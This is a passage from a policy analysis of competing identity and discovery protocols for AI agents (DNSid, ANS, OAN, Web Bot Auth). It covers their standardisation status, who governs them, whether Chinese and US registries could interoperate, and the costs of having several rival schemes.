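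Innovation Labs became a separate company, Known, on 22 September, with Identity Digital as an investor. CircleID's *Known Expands Advisory Council to Advance DNS-Based AI Agent Identity* reports that Known appointed four more advisers on 2 December to broaden adoption. Two of them work for investment firms. Cerf's reputation will lead people to consider DNSid, but the council only advises Known, and registrants have no vote in it.

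Verisign, another domain company, has proposed two new types of DNS record, one holding an agent's connection details and one listing where to find such records. Groundmark, the design without a central registry, comes from Mark Jeftovic and Elliot Noss, the former head of the domain company Tucows. Almost all of these designs would give companies a new reason to buy or renew domain names.

OAN raises a different question about independence because Xu works at CAICT, the Chinese government research institute that also runs a trial identity network for agents. This doesn't make OAN a state project, but a foreign company would want to know who appoints the governing committee before relying on the Root.

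### How finished the specifications are

Anyone can submit an individual Internet-Draft to the IETF, so the phrase "submitted to the IETF", which often appears in news reports, means very little by itself. Such a draft has no official standing and expires after about six months unless the author posts a new version. Many drafts lapse. *Agent Identity Managenment* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), for example, proposed that agent gateways register agents and assign their identifiers. It was last revised on 3 November 2025 and expired the following May.

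A draft advances when a working group adopts it. The group then controls the text and can rewrite or drop it. If the group and the IETF's leadership approve the result, the IETF publishes it as an RFC, a numbered document that no longer changes. Some RFCs aren't standards and only describe an experiment or provide information. Courtney and colleagues submitted the second version of ANS as an informational document outside any working group, so publication wouldn't have made it an IETF standard.

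| Proposal | Status | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP Message Signatures, which Web Bot Auth uses | Published IETF standard | 2024 |
| Web Bot Auth | Working-group draft | Adopted September 2026 |
| OAuth Client ID Metadata Document | Working-group draft | 2026 |
| DNSid | Individual draft | First submitted 30 April 2026; still individual on 2 December |
| Verisign's DNS records | Individual draft | Submitted 5 June 2026 |
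| ANS, first version | Individual draft, since replaced | May 2025; expiry date 17 November 2025 |
| ANS, second version | Individual draft | April 2026 text; expiry date 15 October 2026 |
| ANS at the Linux Foundation | Seven draft documents | Project launched 10 November 2026 |
| IAIP and MACP, for agent gateways | Individual drafts | Cited versions expired August and September 2026 |
| A2A 1.0 | Released by its own project | March 2026 |
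| OAN | Evolving design, outside the standards bodies | Monograph of November 2026 |
| GB/Z 185-2026 | Published Chinese guidance | 26 June 2026 |

The Linux Foundation announced in November that the ANS specification was "now formalized", but the project's home page lists the documents as drafts under active development. Both can be true if "formalized" means that a committee now manages the text, though developers should still expect it to change.

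The IETF has begun to sort through the proposals for finding agents. It held an exploratory session called DAWN in Vienna in July, and Domain Brief reported in early September that participants were still discussing a charter and had not formed a working group. At the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which standardises web technology, a community group is working on an agent protocol based on decentralized identifiers. Its report, *Project Progress*, lists authentication, authorization, descriptions and discovery among the unfinished parts. Community groups can publish proposals, but these aren't W3C standards.

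However, official status is a poor guide to how widely a protocol is used. A2A runs in production although no traditional standards body has approved it. *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (Edwards, 2026), written for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, compared the protocols by downloads, programming activity and GitHub stars as of 19 November. Communication between agents has largely settled on A2A, and access to tools on MCP. Identity and delegation are the least settled, with many overlapping proposals and no clear winner. Heavily announced specifications were often not the widely used ones.

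Edwards runs two companies, cheqd and Authrty, and cheqd builds tools for decentralized identifiers and credentials. Edwards's conclusion that identity is still open, and that these technologies are most relevant there, suits cheqd's business. But Edwards also found that Web Bot Auth, which uses neither, has the most downloads of the identity projects. That finding is easier to believe because it goes against Edwards's interest, though Edwards points out that Web Bot Auth has a narrower job than the projects that also cover delegation.

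The projects also overlap less than a list of their names suggests. Rudra notes that ANS handles identity and uses the record format of DNS-AID, another Linux Foundation project, which handles discovery. A search tool for ANS follows the Agentic Resource Discovery specification, and AGNTCY's directory can check ANS identities. Companies also back several projects at once. Cisco started AGNTCY, and a Cisco engineer co-wrote both ANS drafts. Cloudflare proposed Web Bot Auth and supports ANS. A company's place on a list of supporters is therefore weak evidence of which design it will use.

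### If Chinese and American systems don't recognise each other

Suppose the boiler firm's agent tries to order pumps directly from a manufacturer in Ningbo. The manufacturer's agent has a Chinese identity code, and the firm's agent has an ANS name. Each can produce a valid signature, but neither recognises the organisation that vouches for the other.

The firm could also register in China, if a provider accepts foreign companies. It would more likely buy through a large trading platform that both sides already use. The platform would take a commission on a sale that the two agents could have arranged themselves.

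Politics could prevent the systems from working together even if they are technically compatible. In 2010 GoDaddy stopped selling new .cn names after CNNIC, which runs the .cn domain, began to demand photographs and signed forms from registrants. Both organisations are now involved in registering agents, GoDaddy through ANS and CNNIC through Alibaba Cloud's service, and they still disagree about how much a registrant must reveal. American sanctions or Chinese rules on sending data abroad could also stop a registry from serving some companies.

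Passports suggest how little the two sides would need to share. Each country signs the chips in its own passports, and border officers elsewhere check the signatures with keys that governments exchange. No world passport office exists, and recognising a passport doesn't oblige anyone to admit its holder. A similar bridge for agents would need only:

- a list from each side of the registries it stands behind, with their public keys
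- a few agreed codes for what a registry checked, such as "company exists" or "controls this domain"
- a signed status, no more than an hour old, that shows nobody has cancelled the registration
- a contact at each registry who must answer complaints by a deadline

Each side's software would have to support the other's signature methods, since China has its own standard, SM2. Each agent should carry its own registration status, so that neither registry learns who is checking whom. The two sides could keep separate directories, message formats and rules for removing agents.

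The firm could use the bridge to confirm that the manufacturer exists and that a Chinese registry vouches for it. The bridge wouldn't help much if the pumps arrived broken, because the firm would still have to complain to a foreign company under foreign law. A payment that the bank releases only on delivery would cover that risk better.

Engineers could build this in months, but nobody has shown that it works between the two countries. Xu lists coordination between several Roots as unfinished, so even two networks that both use OAN may not yet recognise each other. China's July initiative invites cooperation on identifying agents, which gives the two sides a subject for negotiation. A trial with one Chinese registry, one American registry and a few dozen exporters would be a good start.

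### Whether competing protocols help or harm

Agent Community's *The Emerging Agent Discovery Stack* (2026) argues for letting the proposals compete, because experiments have shown that "finding an agent" is several separate jobs, such as locating its address, reading its description and checking who is responsible for it. Agent Community is promoting its own discovery specification and its bid for .agent, but the history of ANS supports the argument, since the second version replaced most of the first within a year. If governments had made the first version compulsory in 2025, every registrant would have had to start again.

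Competition is also a check on self-interest. Companies that sell domain names or credentials will tend to conclude that agents need what they sell. When several designs are in use, buyers can compare them.

But supporting several designs costs a small firm more than it costs a large platform per firm served. If one scheme costs the boiler firm 200 euros a year in fees and a technician's time, five would cost 1,000 euros, more than it earns from four visits. A platform that spent a million euros supporting all five for 100,000 firms would pay 10 euros per firm. The longer several schemes remain in use, the more sensible it becomes for a small firm to let one platform handle everything. Once the firm's ratings and customers are on that platform, it is harder to leave.

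Open Source Watch expects a shared standard to weaken the large AI platforms, because businesses could insist on checking any supplier's agents independently. It also describes ANS as "more of a roadmap than reality". The platforms also have a strong position in the open projects. David Nalley of Amazon Web Services chairs the governing board of the Agentic AI Foundation, which promotes open protocols for agents. Amazon is a natural member, since few others can pay for years of standards work, but it also has a commercial interest in protecting its own marketplace.

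An open protocol doesn't prevent this concentration by itself. Anyone can run an email server, yet a few large providers decide whether most messages reach an inbox or a spam folder. Web Bot Auth may become concentrated in the same way. Any operator can use its signatures, but Cloudflare treats an agent as verified only if the operator has registered its keys with Cloudflare.

The harm from competing systems depends on what they compete over. Translation software can mostly fix incompatible message formats, and AI has made that software cheap to write. Rival lists of trusted agents are worse because each list's owner can decide who gets customers. Regulators could leave the formats alone and require the companies that run the largest assistants and marketplaces to publish their criteria for accepting a registry, apply the same criteria to their own agents, and give reasons when they reject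 a registry.

Registrants also need to be able to leave a registry. Under ANS, the boiler firm could move to another registry and keep its domain, but its record of good conduct would help it only if the new registry and its customers accepted the old registry's log. GoDaddy's seems to be the only production registry so far, so the firm has nowhere to move yet.
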